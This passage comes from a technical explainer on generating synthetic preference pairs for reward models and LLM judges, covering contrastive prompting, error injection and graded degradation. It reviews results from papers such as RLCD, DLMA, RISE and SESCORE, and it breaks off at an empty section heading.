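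### A cleaner label for a less natural answer

With AI feedback, a language model ranks two ordinary replies to the same prompt. The ranking is noisy when the replies are about equally good, as in the smear example.

In the simplified model, RLCD labels pairs more accurately than AI feedback, but most of its pairs have differences that are easy to see. Suppose the scoring model's error on each reply is as large as the natural variation between replies. AI feedback then labels 75% of all pairs correctly, but only 52.8% of close pairs, where quality differs by at most 0.2. RLCD's contrasting prompts, with d = 3, label 57.4% of close pairs correctly, but close pairs make up only 1.2% of the data, compared with 11% under AI feedback.

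The reward model may also rarely have to score text like the rejected response later, since ordinary prompts seldom produce deliberately toxic or useless replies. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) criticises RLCD for this. Its own method samples 64 ordinary answers and uses an existing reward model to pick the best and the worst. Added to human-labeled data, these pairs improved reward models more than RLCD's pairs did.

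That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts, because the two methods' answers also came from different models. The model in training wrote the West-of-N answers, but for RLCD, Pace and colleagues used summaries by Google's PaLM 2 and the dialogue data that Yang's team had published.

Ordinary answers can also be too similar. In *Olmo 3*, GPT ranked answers from a pool of mostly strong models, and the resulting pairs brought no gain and sometimes did harm. The paper suggests that the chosen and rejected answers may have differed too little.

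### The experiments of 2023

Yang and colleagues tested RLCD on three tasks: replying harmlessly to conversations that often contain toxic text, giving helpful advice, and outlining a story from a premise. Each task had about 40,000 prompts. They always trained LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and generated the preference pairs with either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B.

GPT-4 and people compared RLCD's outputs with those of AI feedback, the untrained model, and context distillation, which fine-tunes the model on the answers to the positive prompt and uses no rejected responses. For each entry below, GPT-4 judged 1,000 pairs and people judged 200. The percentage is how often GPT-4 preferred RLCD. The number in parentheses is RLCD's average score from people, on a scale where 4.5 is a tie and 8 is the maximum.

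| RLCD compared with | Model that wrote the pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7B | 82.8% (5.44) | 90.7% (6.52) | 76.0% (6.02) |
| AI feedback | 7B | 84.8% (5.62) | 85.4% (5.88) | 78.5% (5.97) |
| Context distillation | 7B | 69.7% (4.51) | 89.5% (5.73) | 71.8% (5.67) |
| Untrained model | 30B | 78.9% (5.59) | 81.3% (6.42) | 55.7% (5.03) |
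| AI feedback | 30B | 60.3% (4.71) | 47.8% (4.51) | 35.9% (4.76) |
| Context distillation | 30B | 64.5% (4.80) | 74.9% (5.72) | 62.2% (5.78) |

RLCD easily beat AI feedback with the small generator, but the two were close with the larger one, where GPT-4 preferred AI feedback's story outlines and people slightly preferred RLCD's.

A further test helps explain the change. The researchers kept RLCD's pairs but had the generator score them afterwards, as in AI feedback. At 7B, GPT-4 preferred the version that took its labels from the prompts in 76% to 89% of comparisons. At 30B, the figure was 54.6% for harmlessness, 47.3% for helpfulness and 36.4% for outlines. The 7B model was better at writing a contrast than at recognising one, but the 30B model could do both. RLCD's advantage over scoring would probably be smaller with the much stronger judges available now.

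The second test used RLCD's positive prompt to generate both answers for AI feedback. GPT-4 still preferred RLCD in 81.2% of harmlessness and 89.9% of helpfulness comparisons, so the gain at 7B did not come from better prompting alone.

Length may explain some of the results. With pairs from the 7B model, RLCD's answers on the helpfulness task averaged 118 tokens (word pieces), compared with 35 for AI feedback. With pairs from the 30B model, the averages were 108 and 85, and RLCD's lead disappeared. But RLCD's outlines at 30B were also longer than AI feedback's, at 139 tokens to 89, and they did worse in GPT-4's evaluation.

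These comparisons evaluate the trained assistant. The researchers also tested the reward models on 2,000 human-labeled pairs per task. The table shows the reward models' accuracy on those pairs. It also shows the accuracy of their training labels, as estimated by a separate reward model trained on human preferences.

| Method and generator | Harmlessness: labels | Harmlessness: reward model | Helpfulness: labels | Helpfulness: reward model |
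|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback, 7B | 44% | 35.6% | 56% | 60.6% |
| RLCD, 7B | 54% | 52.4% | 68% | 64.4% |
| AI feedback, 30B | 46% | 45.7% | 66% | 66.2% |
| RLCD, 30B | 60% | 55.9% | 74% | 66.7% |

RLCD's reward models for harmlessness predicted human choices barely better than chance, yet the assistants trained with them did well. People's labels on such conversations can be unreliable, and a reward model may need only a rough preference for refusals to make an assistant less harmful. Either way, an assistant's good performance is weak evidence that its reward model judges responses well.

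The helpfulness results at 30B fit the trade-off described above. RLCD's labels were 8 points more accurate than AI feedback's, but its reward model was only 0.5 points more accurate, which is within the noise for 2,000 pairs. Perhaps the reward model had less to learn from RLCD's pairs, even though their labels were more accurate.

AI feedback's harmlessness scores were all below chance, so it is a weak baseline. This may be because a small model asked which reply is "less harmful" reacts to the word "harmful" and picks the worse one. When the researchers gave the 30B scorer worked examples, the resulting reward model reached 57.0%, slightly above RLCD's 55.9%. GPT-4 then preferred AI feedback for harmlessness in 57.9% of comparisons and RLCD for helpfulness in 56.9%. The assistant trained with AI feedback had begun giving much the same vague apology to very different messages, including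 one that only mentioned a flight from Los Angeles to Atlanta.

### Scoring the pair again with the same prompts

Since a generator can ignore its prompt, the label needs some check. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, use the contrasting prompts a second time. Their method, DLMA, takes a chosen response a and a rejected response b and computes

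R = log[ p(a | x, good prompt) / p(a | x, bad prompt) ] − log[ p(b | x, good prompt) / p(b | x, bad prompt) ].

R is high when the good prompt favours a more strongly than it favours b. Computing R requires only the probabilities the model assigns to each text, so the model doesn't have to write a judgment.

On 1,000 pairs that Llama-2-7B had written under contrasting prompts, the sign of R matched human choices 79.4% of the time, compared with 56.8% when the model was asked which reply was better. But on an existing dataset of replies from other sources, the sign of R was correct only 51.0% of the time.

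One explanation is that R partly detects which prompt produced a reply. If the positive prompt usually gives the better reply, detecting the prompt is usually enough to label the replies correctly without judging their quality. This can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4's preferences still tended to agree with R when Llama-2-7B wrote both replies under the same prompt. Liu and colleagues suggest that replies from the same model are alike in most respects other than the wanted attribute, so that attribute accounts for more of the difference between them.

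DLMA then trains the assistant with direct preference optimization. The usual loss pushes the gap between the two responses above zero, while DLMA's pushes it above 0.2·R, with R limited to between −40 and 40. The initial push has 0.9997 of its maximum strength for a pair with R = 40, and 0.23 for a pair with R = −6. A doubtful label therefore has less effect, but the training never reverses it, even when R is negative and the rejected response is probably better.

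When GPT-4 compared answers from 7-billion-parameter models to a set of safety prompts, it preferred DLMA's 43% of the time and RLCD's 25% of the time, and the rest were ties. Much of this lead may come from the training algorithm. DLMA beat a version of itself that used PPO, as RLCD does, by 42% to 15%, a wider margin than its 30% to 17% win over a version without R.

Liu and colleagues also tried a pair of prompts that breaks the rule that the two should be worded similarly. The positive prompt lists ten principles, such as respecting privacy, while the negative prompt is a short paragraph that asks only for helpful detail. They report similar effects but give no figures. The rule may matter less for training an assistant than for training an evaluator, but nobody tested this here. Yang and colleagues argue for the rule from intuition, not from an experiment with prompts that break it.

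### When the negative prompt is ignored, announced or overdone

The generator sometimes doesn't follow the prompts. When asked for the easiest way to make someone cry, Llama-2-7B suggested telling them "you never loved them" under the positive prompt and cutting onions under the negative one. The label assigned by construction is therefore backwards, as the pair's R score of −6.0 correctly indicates. In one of Yang and colleagues' pairs, a user wants to vandalise a mailbox. LLaMA-7B's chosen response begins "OK then" and gives a nonsensical procedure, while the rejected one is about email settings.

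Smaller or more specialised models may not respond to the prompts at all. Pace and colleagues asked for summaries using pairs of prompts that differed by one adjective, such as "accurate" or "inaccurate". They had to use PaLM 2 because their own summarising model could not take the adjective into account.

A generator can also follow the negative prompt too literally and repeat its wording. For the same mailbox request, LLaMA-30B's rejected response includes the phrases "your unethical, immoral, illegal desires" and "I help you do evil", which echo the negative prompt. Few people who give harmful advice talk this way. A reward model could learn to reject the response by its vocabulary without learning why vandalism is harmful.

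Scoring the pair again with the same prompts doesn't fix this, and may make it worse. One of Liu and colleagues' negative prompts says that the AI is "able to generate any kind of content". When a user asked how to embarrass someone, the rejected response began "By generating content that embarrasses them". That pair scored 50.2, while a pair whose rejected response gave plain instructions for a property scam scored only 6.5, partly because its chosen response also described such scams. A phrase copied from the negative prompt is much less likely under the positive one, so it raises R whether or not it makes the reply more harmful.

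Other generators exaggerate when asked for a bad answer. *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2025) gave GPT the question of when Virgin Australia started operating, along with a good answer, and asked for an unhelpful one. GPT replied, "Virgin Australia definitely exists and has airplanes that fly to different places." An assistant trying to answer would be more likely to give a wrong date. An evaluator can reject GPT's answer just by noticing that it contains no date, which doesn't help it tell a right date from a wrong one.

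The prompt in *Cooper* (2025) is meant to prevent such easy cases in mathematics. It gives the generator a correct solution and instructs it to write a wrong one that sounds plausible and has a similar length. This applies the idea of surface similarity to the answers themselves. But the prompt also requires wrong reasoning "throughout", whereas a natural error may be one bad step in an otherwise sound solution.

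### Special prompts for the chosen response only

Some recent methods avoid these problems by not prompting for bad behaviour. *EvoLM* (2026) tests a variant in which the generator gets a rubric, or list of grading criteria, when it writes the chosen response and a plain prompt when it writes the rejected one. The rejected response is then an ordinary answer, and nothing in the prompt leads the model to announce or exaggerate a fault. However, the expected difference in quality is smaller, and the chosen response may repeat wording from the rubric. *EvoLM*'s main training run instead pairs current answers with answers from earlier in training, which needs no special prompt.

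*Open Character Training* (2025) also uses a persona. GLM 4.5 Air is given a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, to express a set of character traits, and its replies become the chosen responses. The model being trained writes the rejected ones. Because the chosen and rejected responses always come from different models, cues to which model wrote a response can again reveal whether it was chosen. This matters less for training an assistant than for training an evaluator.

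Some evidence suggests that, when training assistants, the rejected response matters less than the chosen one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of chosen responses drives most of the improvement, and that a larger contrast between the two responses helps mainly because it tends to come with better chosen responses. This finding doesn't carry over directly to reward models, because they don't learn to write the chosen response. They learn only from how the two responses differ, so an unnatural rejected response can spoil a pair even when the chosen response is excellent.

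## Putting errors into a finished answer, once or by degrees

Error injection copies most of the rejected response from the chosen one, so most of the text stays natural. The tone and layout are almost the same, so an evaluator can't identify the rejected response by its overall style and has to find the change and recognise it as a fault. The changed words can still contain perturbation artifacts.

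### From a finished answer to a flawed copy

The developer chooses a kind of error, has a model or program rewrite the answer to include it while keeping the same style and length, and checks that the rewrite contains the error. Suppose the instruction is "How do I soft-boil an egg? Answer in two sentences." and the finished answer is "Lower the egg into boiling water, wait six minutes and cool it under the tap. Heat reaches the yolk last, so it stays runny."

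| Kind of error | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| Wrong fact | "boiling water" becomes "lukewarm water" |
| Changed number | "six minutes" becomes "twelve minutes" |
| Broken inference | "so it stays runny" becomes "so it sets first" |
| Omitted part | The answer no longer mentions cooling the egg |
| Violated constraint | A full stop after "minutes" turns two sentences into three |

Some of these changes are easier to check than others. A program can count sentences to confirm that the answer violates the constraint. It can also confirm that a number changed, but someone has to know that twelve minutes is too long. Leaving out the cooling makes the answer shorter, so if many pairs contain omissions, an evaluator can learn to prefer the longer answer.

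The RISE method applies these steps to mathematics. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, sorted the mistakes of the open model Qwen2-7B and found that about 75% were slips inside an otherwise sensible step, such as a miscalculation or a missing term. They then had models make the same kinds of slips on purpose. The model solves a problem five times, and the researchers pick a solution with the right final answer. For each step of that solution, they give the same model the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself, and tell it to replace, swap or delete something. The model changes around ten tokens.

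The researchers keep an edited step only if its Levenshtein distance from the original is small. Levenshtein distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. This check doesn't test whether the edit made the step wrong. Xu, Yu and colleagues think even small models will almost always introduce an error, because nearly any change to a number or symbol breaks a calculation. Some changes don't, such as swapping the two terms of a sum.

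They trained the answering model on these pairs and on ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, using direct preference optimization. Qwen2-7B's accuracy rose from 85.4% to 88.4% on school mathematics and from 52.2% to 59.9% on MATH, the set of competition problems. In their ablation study, reduced versions of the method still scored 58.1% to 59.4% on MATH, so no single part accounts for most of the gain.

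When the two texts in a pair are nearly identical, this kind of training can lower the probability of the correct step along with the wrong one, because they share most of their words. The researchers therefore added a term to the loss that raises the correct text's probability whenever it falls below its starting value. A reward model doesn't have this problem because it doesn't generate text, but it must give very different scores to two texts that differ by ten tokens.

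### Edits by rule and edits by a language model

A program can also make the changes without a language model. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests LLM judges with five such changes to a good answer: cutting off its last sentences, shuffling its sentences, changing its numbers, removing its names, and repeating some of its sentences at the end. The last change makes the worse answer longer, which shows whether a judge rewards length.

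Rules take little compute, are repeatable, and leave an exact record of what changed. But they ignore meaning, so they can fail to introduce the intended error. When an answer has no number to change or only one sentence to shuffle, the "degraded" copy is identical to the original and the label is meaningless. KC's 200 judgments per language equal ten answers times five edits, two severities and two orders, so no items can have been discarded. The rule for names looks for capitalised or name-like words, but Hindi and Arabic, two of the four languages tested, have no capital letters.

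A language model can make an error that fits its surroundings, sometimes so well that it does no harm. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Xu, Tuan and colleagues, 2022) used edits by both a program and language models to train SESCORE, an automatic metric that scores a translation or caption by comparing it with a reference text. The program deleted or swapped words at random, while the language models filled gaps with new or replacement words. When the researchers trained a metric on one of these four edits at a time, insertions helped least. They think this is because a model that is given the whole sentence tends to insert something harmless.

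The follow-up paper, *SESCORE2* (2022), notes that errors written by a model carry that model's biases and may not be very diverse, so its method builds errors from material retrieved from other texts. The problem matters more when one model makes every rejected response. If that model always changes dates and never reverses a cause and its effect, the evaluator gets no practice with causal errors.

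Rules can also supply wrong answers when a model makes too few mistakes. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) scores a step of a mathematical solution by how much it raises the probability of the right final answer compared with four wrong ones. The wrong answers normally come from the model itself, but if the problem is so easy that the model keeps getting it right, a program makes them by changing an operator or flipping a sign.

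### A judge for images trained on altered captions

In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) used error injection to train a model to judge answers about images. They started with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an open 11-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The same model wrote the answers, altered them and learned to judge them, without human raters or a stronger model. The researchers took 100,000 questions from the public LLaVA-OneVision collection.

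For captions and other long answers, the model answered each question twice. One answer became the chosen response, and the other became the rejected response after the model altered some of its details. The two therefore differ in the altered details and in all the ways that two ordinary answers differ. This makes the alteration harder to spot by comparing the texts. It also makes the label less certain, because the second answer may have been better before it was altered.

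The researchers used six prompts that instruct the model to replace one or two details with "alternative details" and keep the original length, structure and style. Some also specify whether the change should come near the beginning, middle or end. None mentions an error, so the model has no request for bad behaviour to announce or exaggerate. But an alternative detail can be true. The printed prompts don't mention the picture, and if the model replaced a lawn in the caption with the tree beside it, the caption would still be accurate.

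The model can also change too much. In the paper's example, the chosen response describes a busy downtown with glass skyscrapers of 40 to 50 stories reflecting the afternoon sun. The rejected response describes a quiet suburb with colonial buildings of 10 to 15 stories, whose "brick facades absorb the evening moonlight". This changes far more than two details, and a judge could reject it without looking at the picture, since colonial buildings don't have 15 stories and brick doesn't visibly absorb moonlight.

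Altering details doesn't work for short answers, because changing "The answer is A" to "The answer is D" often makes the answer obviously wrong and doesn't imitate a mistake in reasoning. For multiple-choice and numerical questions, Lin and colleagues instead sampled 16 answers, took the most common one as the chosen response and picked a different one at random as the rejected response. The rejected responses are errors the model makes naturally, but the chosen and rejected labels depend on the most common answer being right.

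The researchers used a question only if at least five of the 16 answers agreed. This rule removes almost no questions with four options, because some option must get at least five votes unless each gets exactly four. If the model guesses at random, an even split happens only 1.5% of the time. The majority answer would be right in a quarter of those random-guessing cases, and so would the rejected answer.

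The researchers then trained the judge on its own written judgments for four rounds, much as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. *Self-Taught Evaluators* required only one right judgment out of 15, but their filter was far stricter. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept the pair only if the judge chose the labeled response both times.

With one judgment per order, a judge that guesses at random would keep 25% of the pairs, and one that always picks the first answer would keep none. The untrained model kept 19%, so it was probably choosing by position much of the time. By the fourth round, the share had risen to 43%. The strict filter removes many wrong labels, but it also removes difficult pairs, so the judge trains mostly on comparisons it can already make.

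The researchers tested the judge on two benchmarks of answers about images, VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench. "Hallucination" means describing things that aren't in the picture.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench overall | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Multimodal RewardBench overall | Safety | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.383 | 0.297 | 0.304 | 0.549 | 0.499 | 0.317 | 0.565 |
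| Round 1 | 0.452 | 0.398 | 0.362 | 0.596 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.651 |
| Round 2 | 0.521 | 0.453 | 0.529 | 0.580 | 0.521 | 0.304 | 0.693 |
| Round 3 | 0.488 | 0.425 | 0.426 | 0.612 | 0.538 | 0.307 | 0.701 |
| Round 4 | 0.538 | 0.503 | 0.514 | 0.596 | 0.539 | 0.329 | 0.689 |
| GPT-4o | 0.624 | 0.491 | 0.676 | 0.705 | 0.713 | 0.668 | 0.872 |

The overall score on VL-RewardBench rose from 0.383 to 0.538, about the same as Llama-3.2-90B (0.539) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.536). The paper's abstract gives the final score as 0.51, without explaining the difference. The judge beat GPT-4o only in the general category. Scores also moved a lot between rounds. The hallucination score fell by 10 points in round 3 and rose by 9 in round 4, so small differences in the table mean little. Because the researchers used these two benchmarks to decide when to stop training, the final scores may be slightly too high.

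Guessing should score about 0.5 on pairs like these, unless the judge has to pick the right answer in both orders. If it doesn't have to, the untrained model was picking the hallucinated answer 70% of the time, and training brought it to roughly chance. That is a real improvement, but it may come mostly from losing a bias, such as a preference for more detailed answers, rather than from learning to check details against the picture.

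One of the paper's examples shows this habit. One response says a bus is blue and the other says it is red. After one round, the judge writes that both are accurate and prefers the response that says red because it has more detail. After the third round, it prefers the same response because the other has the colour wrong. The verdict is the same both times, so measuring accuracy alone wouldn't have shown the improvement in reasoning. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, people preferred the reasoning from later rounds in 55% of cases and the earlier reasoning in 10%.

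For the short answers, Lin and colleagues also tried using the datasets' answer keys, instead of majority voting, to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. The judge trained on majority votes did better, by an average of 8.6% on VL-RewardBench's reasoning questions and 9.5% on the visual questions in Multimodal RewardBench. This is the most surprising result, because the answer keys should have given cleaner labels.

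The majority-vote set did better partly because it was larger. The judge's verdicts matched more of its labels, so more of its pairs passed the filter. This is to be expected, because the judge started out as the model whose votes produced those labels. When the researchers cut the majority-vote set to the size of the other set, its lead shrank but didn't disappear.

For the rest, they suggest that a right verdict may come with bad reasoning. In one example, a response copies a long number from the image with too many zeros. The judge correctly rejects it, but only because the other response says more about the font and layout. Majority voting doesn't check the reasoning either, so this can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps bad reasoning is less common when the label matches the answer the model already favors, since the model can then give a reason for it. If so, majority votes partly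 teach the judge to rely on the answers it already favors, which won't help on questions where those answers are wrong.

The safety score barely rose, from 0.317 to 0.329. Lin and colleagues think this is because they never asked the model for toxic or biased answers, so the judge's training data included no harmful rejected responses. This is plausible but can't be a general rule, because the Llama judge in *Self-Taught Evaluators* gained 22 points on safety without any safety data. That judge had 70 billion parameters and started from a much higher score, so it may already have been able to recognize unsafe answers.

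The judge also became worse at comparing some ordinary captions. Its correctness score fell from 0.58 to 0.52 on the part of Multimodal RewardBench that uses NoCaps captions, though it rose from 0.54 to 0.64 on another part, VisitBench. The researchers attribute the drop to the greater variety of objects in the NoCaps pictures. Another possible reason is that natural caption errors look different from altered details.

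### Changing one step of a solution and keeping the rest

In a long piece of reasoning, an injected error can contradict the text around it. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) uses injected errors to help train a model that solves problems with images. A stronger language model rewrites exactly one step in one of the model's correct solutions. A program then checks that only one step changed materially and that the numbering and format are intact. From each pair of correct and altered solutions, the model in training learns to detect the error, find the step that contains it and choose the correct version.

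The researchers do this because a naturally wrong solution may contain several interacting errors, which makes it hard to say where it went wrong. When they edit only one step, they know where the error is. An invented problem illustrates the drawback. A shop has 12 boxes of 6 pens, gives away 22 pens and divides the rest equally among 5 schools.

| Step | Correct solution | One step rewritten | Solution continued from the error |
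|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 6 = 72 | 12 × 6 = 62 | 12 × 6 = 62 |
| 2 | 72 − 22 = 50 | 72 − 22 = 50 | 62 − 22 = 40 |
| 3 | 50 ÷ 5 = 10 | 50 ÷ 5 = 10 | 40 ÷ 5 = 8 |

In the rewritten version, step 2 uses 72, which step 1 never produced. An evaluator can find the error by checking whether the numbers match from one step to the next, without calculating 12 times 6. A model that made this mistake naturally would usually continue with 62, as in the last column. There all the numbers match, so the evaluator has to do the multiplication to find the error.

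Some of StructReward's rejected solutions may also end with the right answer, because its checks on the edited solution don't require the final answer to change. This is reasonable for teaching a model to locate bad steps. In a preference pair, such solutions teach an evaluator to consider more than the final answer, but they do so through contradictions that rarely occur in practice.

The rewritten steps seem to have helped a little. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 64.4 on four benchmarks, compared with 63.0 without them. The researchers report one run of each and no measure of variation between runs. The result is also weak evidence about separate evaluators, because the researchers trained the model that solves the problems. Since a different, stronger model writes the changed step, that step may also contain cues that another model wrote it.

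RISE avoids the contradiction by limiting each edited pair to a single step. The same correct steps come before it and nothing comes after it, so no later step can contradict the error.

An earlier method, *Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), lets the error spread instead. It takes a correct solution from the model and keeps the steps up to some intermediate point. The model then rewrites the rest at a higher temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, and repeats this until the final answer is wrong. Because the model writes each new step after reading the previous ones, a mistake affects the steps that follow. The training loss covers only the part after the split, so the shared correct steps don't count against the rejected solution.

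The error's location is less certain than in StructReward, since it could be anywhere after the split. When Lu and colleagues raised the temperature sharply and kept it high, the model also sometimes produced strings of garbage, which an evaluator could reject without understanding any mathematics. They instead started at 1.1 and added 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4. This made garbage less common, but some probably remains, and even readable text may be slightly strange at these temperatures.

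The labels are quite reliable. A solution with a wrong final answer must contain an error, and one with a right answer usually has sound steps. The researchers checked 369 steps from 87 solutions with correct answers and found errors in only 2. Adding these pairs to ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions improved results on three models. Again, they trained the answering model, not an evaluator.

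### Making an answer worse by degrees

Graded degradation produces several versions of an answer, each worse than the one before. With n versions in a known order, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four versions give six. Here is an invented example for the question about soft-boiled eggs.

| Version | Text | Error added |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lower the egg into boiling water, wait six minutes, then cool it under the tap. The yolk stays runny. | None |
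| B | Lower the egg into boiling water and wait six minutes. The yolk stays runny. | The cooling is missing |
| C | Lower the egg into boiling water and wait twelve minutes. The yolk stays runny. | The time is wrong |
| D | Lower the egg into boiling water and wait twelve minutes. The white stays runny. | The description is wrong |

The pairs, with the better version first, are A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D and C–D. The developer gets six labels from three edits, and the pairs range from small differences to large ones. Because all six pairs reuse the same four texts, they aren't independent evidence.

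A ladder also makes detecting edits less useful as a shortcut. If every pair contains an untouched answer and an edited one, an evaluator that can detect editing gets every label right. In the ladder, B and C are chosen in some pairs and rejected in others. An evaluator that only detects whether a text has been edited is right in the three pairs with A and performs at chance in the other three, for an expected accuracy of 75%.

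The order of the versions is still an assumption, because errors can cancel out. Starting the egg in cold water and waiting twelve minutes are each mistakes on their own, but together they may produce a soft-boiled egg, because the water takes several minutes to heat up.

BabelJudge applies its rules at two severities, 0.3 and 0.6. One rule, for example, cuts off 30% of the sentences at the lower severity and 60% at the higher. KC compares each degraded answer only with the original, not with the other degraded version. The published scores combine both severities, so they don't show whether the judge found the milder damage harder to detect.

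A higher setting doesn't always do more damage either. Cutting 60% of an answer removes everything that cutting 30% does, and more. But shuffling is random, so a high setting can produce a readable order by chance. For padding, the printed formula sets the number of repeated sentences at severity s to s · (0.5 + s), rounded up. This gives 0.24 and 0.66 before rounding for the two severities, so the program would append one sentence in both cases.

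KC tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, in four languages.

| Language | Accuracy | Same verdict in both orders | Chose the padded answer | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.815 | 0.630 | 0.075 | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.250 | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 0.770 | 0.640 | 0.175 | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 0.660 | 0.480 | 0.175 | 0.550 |

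The reliability score starts at 0.6 times the accuracy plus 0.4 times the consistency across orders. It is then reduced if the judge favours one position or chooses more than half of the padded answers. The padding penalty did not apply here.

The judge is clearly weakest in Swahili, where it changed its verdict on more than half of the items when the answers switched places. The other differences between languages are less certain, since each language has only ten original answers. The padding scores for English and Hindi, for instance, correspond to 3 and 10 of 40 judgments. KC describes the edits as deliberately conservative and says they don't cover near-fluent inventions or other subtle factual errors. Failing this test shows a serious problem, but a judge that passes may still miss the errors that models normally make.

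Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, used graded changes to train a reward model that compares replies to a student who has made a mistake in mathematics. People first compared existing replies and agreed on what matters, including whether the tutor finds the mistake, addresses the actual misunderstanding, guides the student with questions and withholds the final answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then rewrote replies according to these criteria.

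For a good reply, Claude wrote five versions, each worse in one respect. For a flawed reply, it wrote four versions, each better in one respect, and another that was better in all four. The flawed reply and its revisions form three levels, with the original at the bottom, the single improvements in the middle and the combined improvement at the top. Factually wrong replies rank below everything else. Comparing these and other very poor replies with all the better ones produced 52,540 easy comparisons, so many that the researchers kept only 854.

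| Kind of pair | Number |
|---|---|
| Original preferred to a version worse in one respect | 2,890 |
| Version better in one respect preferred to the original | 3,332 |
| Version better in all respects preferred to the original | 854 |
| Version better in all respects preferred to one better in a single respect | 3,416 |
| Any better reply preferred to a factually wrong or very poor one | 854 |

Making some replies better and others worse also makes Claude's wording a weak clue to which reply is preferred. If Claude had only made replies worse, a reward model could have learned to reject its wording. A rewritten reply beats its original in 4,186 pairs and loses to it in 2,890, and Claude wrote both replies in 3,416 more. Leaving aside the last row of the table, a reward model that always prefers rewritten replies, and guesses when both are rewritten, would be right about 56% of the time.

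Two readers checked samples of about 126 pairs each and agreed with 97% and 92% of the labels. A reward model with half a billion parameters, trained only on the synthetic pairs, reached an accuracy of 0.69 on 414 pairs with human labels. It reached 0.68 when trained on rankings that the researchers calculated from existing human ratings, and 0.69 when trained on all the data from both sources.

The best result, 0.74, came from adding a single group of synthetic pairs to those rankings. Two groups reached it, one with improved identification of the mistake and one with better-targeted replies. The researchers report that both gains are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.018 and 0.047. But they tried 14 combinations and compared them on the same 414 pairs, so one or two results like this could easily occur by chance. With two larger models, the same combinations scored between 0.68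 and 0.70, compared with 0.69 without synthetic pairs.

The scores for each group don't show a clear advantage for making replies better or for making them worse. Adding replies with worse clarity gave 0.73, and adding replies with better clarity gave 0.69. For targeting, adding worse replies gave 0.71 and adding better ones gave 0.74. Adding replies that gave away the answer brought no benefit, at 0.67.

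### Counting edits instead of weighing faults

A ladder stops an evaluator from relying on whether a text was edited, but the evaluator can still rely on the number of edits. In the egg example, the better version always has fewer edits. Suppose an evaluator subtracts c points for each edit it detects. The score gap is then c in three pairs, 2c in two and 3c in one. The average Bradley–Terry loss is 0.21 with c = 1 and 0.025 with c = 3, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Training can therefore reach a very low loss without teaching the evaluator that a wrong cooking time matters more than a missing rinse under the tap.

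This goes wrong when the answer with fewer faults has more serious ones. A medical answer with one wrong dose is worse than one with three spelling mistakes, but an evaluator that counts edits scores it higher. An ordinary ladder doesn't correct this, because the version with more edits is always the rejected one.

SESCORE (2022) gives direct evidence of the problem and partly solves it. Xu, Tuan and colleagues added up to five errors to a sentence, one at a time, without overwriting earlier ones. After each edit, another language model estimated the probability that the sentence before the edit implied the one after it, and the probability of the reverse. If both were at least 0.9, they took the meaning to be unchanged and subtracted 1 point for a minor error. Otherwise they subtracted 5 for a severe one. A sentence with two minor and two severe errors therefore scored −12, and the lowest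 possible score was −25.

They then trained a second version in which every error counted as 1 point, so the training score was the number of errors. The table compares both versions with expert ratings from two years of a translation competition. The first two columns of results show how well the metric ranked individual translations, and the last two show how well its average scores matched the experts' view of whole translation systems. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

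| Test set | Translations: severity | Translations: count only | Systems: severity | Systems: count only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2020 | 0.273 | 0.249 | 0.706 | 0.549 |
| English to German, 2021 | 0.139 | 0.103 | 0.629 | 0.608 |
| Chinese to English, 2020 | 0.261 | 0.234 | 0.684 | −0.058 |
| Chinese to English, 2021 | 0.108 | 0.097 | 0.501 | 0.278 |

Counting errors worked almost as well for ranking individual translations. For comparing systems it was worse in all four tests, and on the 2020 Chinese test the agreement disappeared. The size of that drop may be partly luck, because each system contributes only one average score to these correlations and a few systems can change them a lot. But counting did worse in every test. A likely reason is that systems differ in how serious their typical errors are as well as in how many they make, and an error count doesn't distinguish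 a system that makes many small errors from one that often changes the meaning.

The same idea could improve a ladder for preference pairs. A developer could pair an answer containing one severe error with one containing three minor errors, and label the second as better. An evaluator that counts edits would get that pair wrong and would have to learn something else. But the label no longer follows from how the developer made the pair, because someone has to decide how serious each error is. SESCORE leaves this to a model that compares meanings, which has trouble with punctuation errors, for example, because its training data doesn't represent them.

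## Checking that the rejected answer is worse and choosing how hard it should be

A label assigned by construction can be wrong for two reasons. The generator may fail to make the rejected response worse, so that the pair is really a tie, or the chosen response may have been bad to begin with. For example, if the chosen response says to soft-boil an egg for twenty minutes and the injected error changes that to six, the rejected response is better, because the yolk is no longer runny after twenty minutes.

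*Anyprefer* (2025), a system for generating preference data, counts a pair as satisfactory only if the preferred answer is correct and the rejected one is incorrect. Many developers check only the rejected answer. Under Anyprefer's grading prompt, the rejected answer should also stay close to the preferred one. If the preferred answer names Paris as the capital of France, a good rejected answer names London, while "France is a country in Europe" strays too far from the question.

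### How often the label is wrong

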